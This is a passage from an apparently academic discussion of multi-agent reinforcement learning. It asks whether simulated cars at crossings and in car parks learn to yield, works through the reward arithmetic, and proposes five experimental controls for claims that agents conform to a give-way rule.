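A car at a crossing can give way by slowing down and still reach its destination. In the first-come-first-served test, the cars followed fixed paths and controlled only their acceleration, so two cars on a collision course could avoid a crash only if at least one changed speed. A car halfway to its destination that waited for 5% of the episode would lose about 0.025 in reward. A crash would lower its total by about 2, counting the penalty and the lost reward for arriving. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if it reduced the car's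 crash risk by more than about 1.25 percentage points.

A parking car counted as giving way only if it abandoned its goal, which reduced its reward by 0.05 and sent it back to searching. It could usually avoid a crash while keeping its goal, by braking or steering around its rival. A car that braked, let its rival pass and then carried on towards the contested space would count as yielding at a crossing but as holding on in the car park, so both sets of results could be true of the same car.

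The training objectives also differ. Pal and colleagues trained cars with a shared objective, so each could benefit from another's quicker journey, whereas each parking car maximised its own reward. But the Tartu cars also had individual rewards, and one of them still gave way each time. Cars can therefore learn to yield without a shared objective when the alternative is a crash.

A shared reward probably matters more when the driver who yields gets little in return. In the emergency-vehicle experiment by Parada and colleagues, ordinary cars moved aside when all the vehicles shared a reward and networks, but not when they had separate ones. In the car park, though, a shared reward might not be enough. If a car dropped its goal, the group's total would fall by 0.05. A rival that already has a goal loses 0.001 per step, so it would have to park about 50 steps sooner to make up the difference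 (or about 25, if the parking reward is discounted), unless dropping the goal also prevented a crash. A gain that large seems unlikely, because the nearer car would often have reached the space first anyway.

A simulation that included both choices would test this explanation. The car park could have an entrance wide enough for only one car, with no penalty for breaking a give-way rule. If the explanation is right, independent learners should take turns at the entrance but keep their goals when they compete for a space. Training a second group with a shared reward would show whether sharing the reward changes either behaviour.

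Cars can also yield without following a particular rule. A claim that yielding emerged without punishment can therefore be correct even if the cars conformed poorly to the official rule, as they did in Tartu.

### Controls for a claim of conformity

A high score is good evidence of a give-way rule only if the score would have been lower under simpler explanations of the agents' behaviour. Five controls test for most of these explanations.

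1. **Behaviour outside the context.** Researchers should measure how often agents stop or drop their goals when the rule does not apply, a rate missing from the car-park results. It also helps to run an agent that ignores the rule through the same test, as Li and colleagues did with one of their planning programs.

2. **Matched situations.** The agents need to meet when they really are in conflict, as they did when Capasso and colleagues started the cars together. Li and colleagues arranged something similar for rules that limit how many agents may occupy a zone. Scripted agents fill the zone before the newcomer arrives and leave only once it reaches the edge, so it cannot simply walk in. At a crossing, researchers could also run each encounter twice, with the second version a mirror image of the first. A car that follows priority to the right should wait in one version and go in the other,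 while a merely cautious car would wait in both.

3. **Unfamiliar partners.** Agents should also meet partners from other training runs, preferably several. When there are two equally common conventions, as there might be for the side of the road, two runs will agree about half the time by luck. Five independent pairings would all agree only about 3% of the time. In another game that Lerer and Peysakhovich tested, one agent used 20 symbols to tell another which of three landmarks to approach. There were at least 6,840 possible codes, so a single pairing of strangers would almost certainly reveal that they had learned different ones.

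4. **Removing the penalty after training.** This test works only if the agents keep learning. A policy with fixed weights will behave the same whatever happens to the reward, unless the agent can observe the penalty. Researchers should therefore continue training with the penalty at zero and compare the agents with a second group that still faces it. Training should last at least as long as the agents originally needed to learn the rule, because a habit may take time to fade. If conformity lasts in both groups, the agents probably have a convention that no longer needs enforcement. If it fades only in the group without the penalty, they were following a norm that depended on the sanction. None of the studies in the table appears to have run this test on a give-way rule.

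5. **A measure of cooperation that does not depend on the rule.** Delay, collisions and the group's total return can all show whether giving way helped anyone. Li and colleagues recorded how many steps the other agents needed to reach their goals and how much reward they received. Weaker models lengthened the others' journeys and lowered their rewards, a loss that the newcomer's own score does not include.

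Group return can be misleading if it includes the penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose a parking car is penalised 0.05 per step for holding on to a contested space, and holds on for ten steps, losing 0.50. If it gives way at once instead, it loses 0.05 for dropping its goal and 0.15 during 50 extra steps of searching, a total of 0.20. Giving way raises its return by 0.30, even though it parks 50 steps later. If the penalty for holding on is left out, giving way lowers its return by 0.20, so any benefit to the group must come from the other cars' gains.
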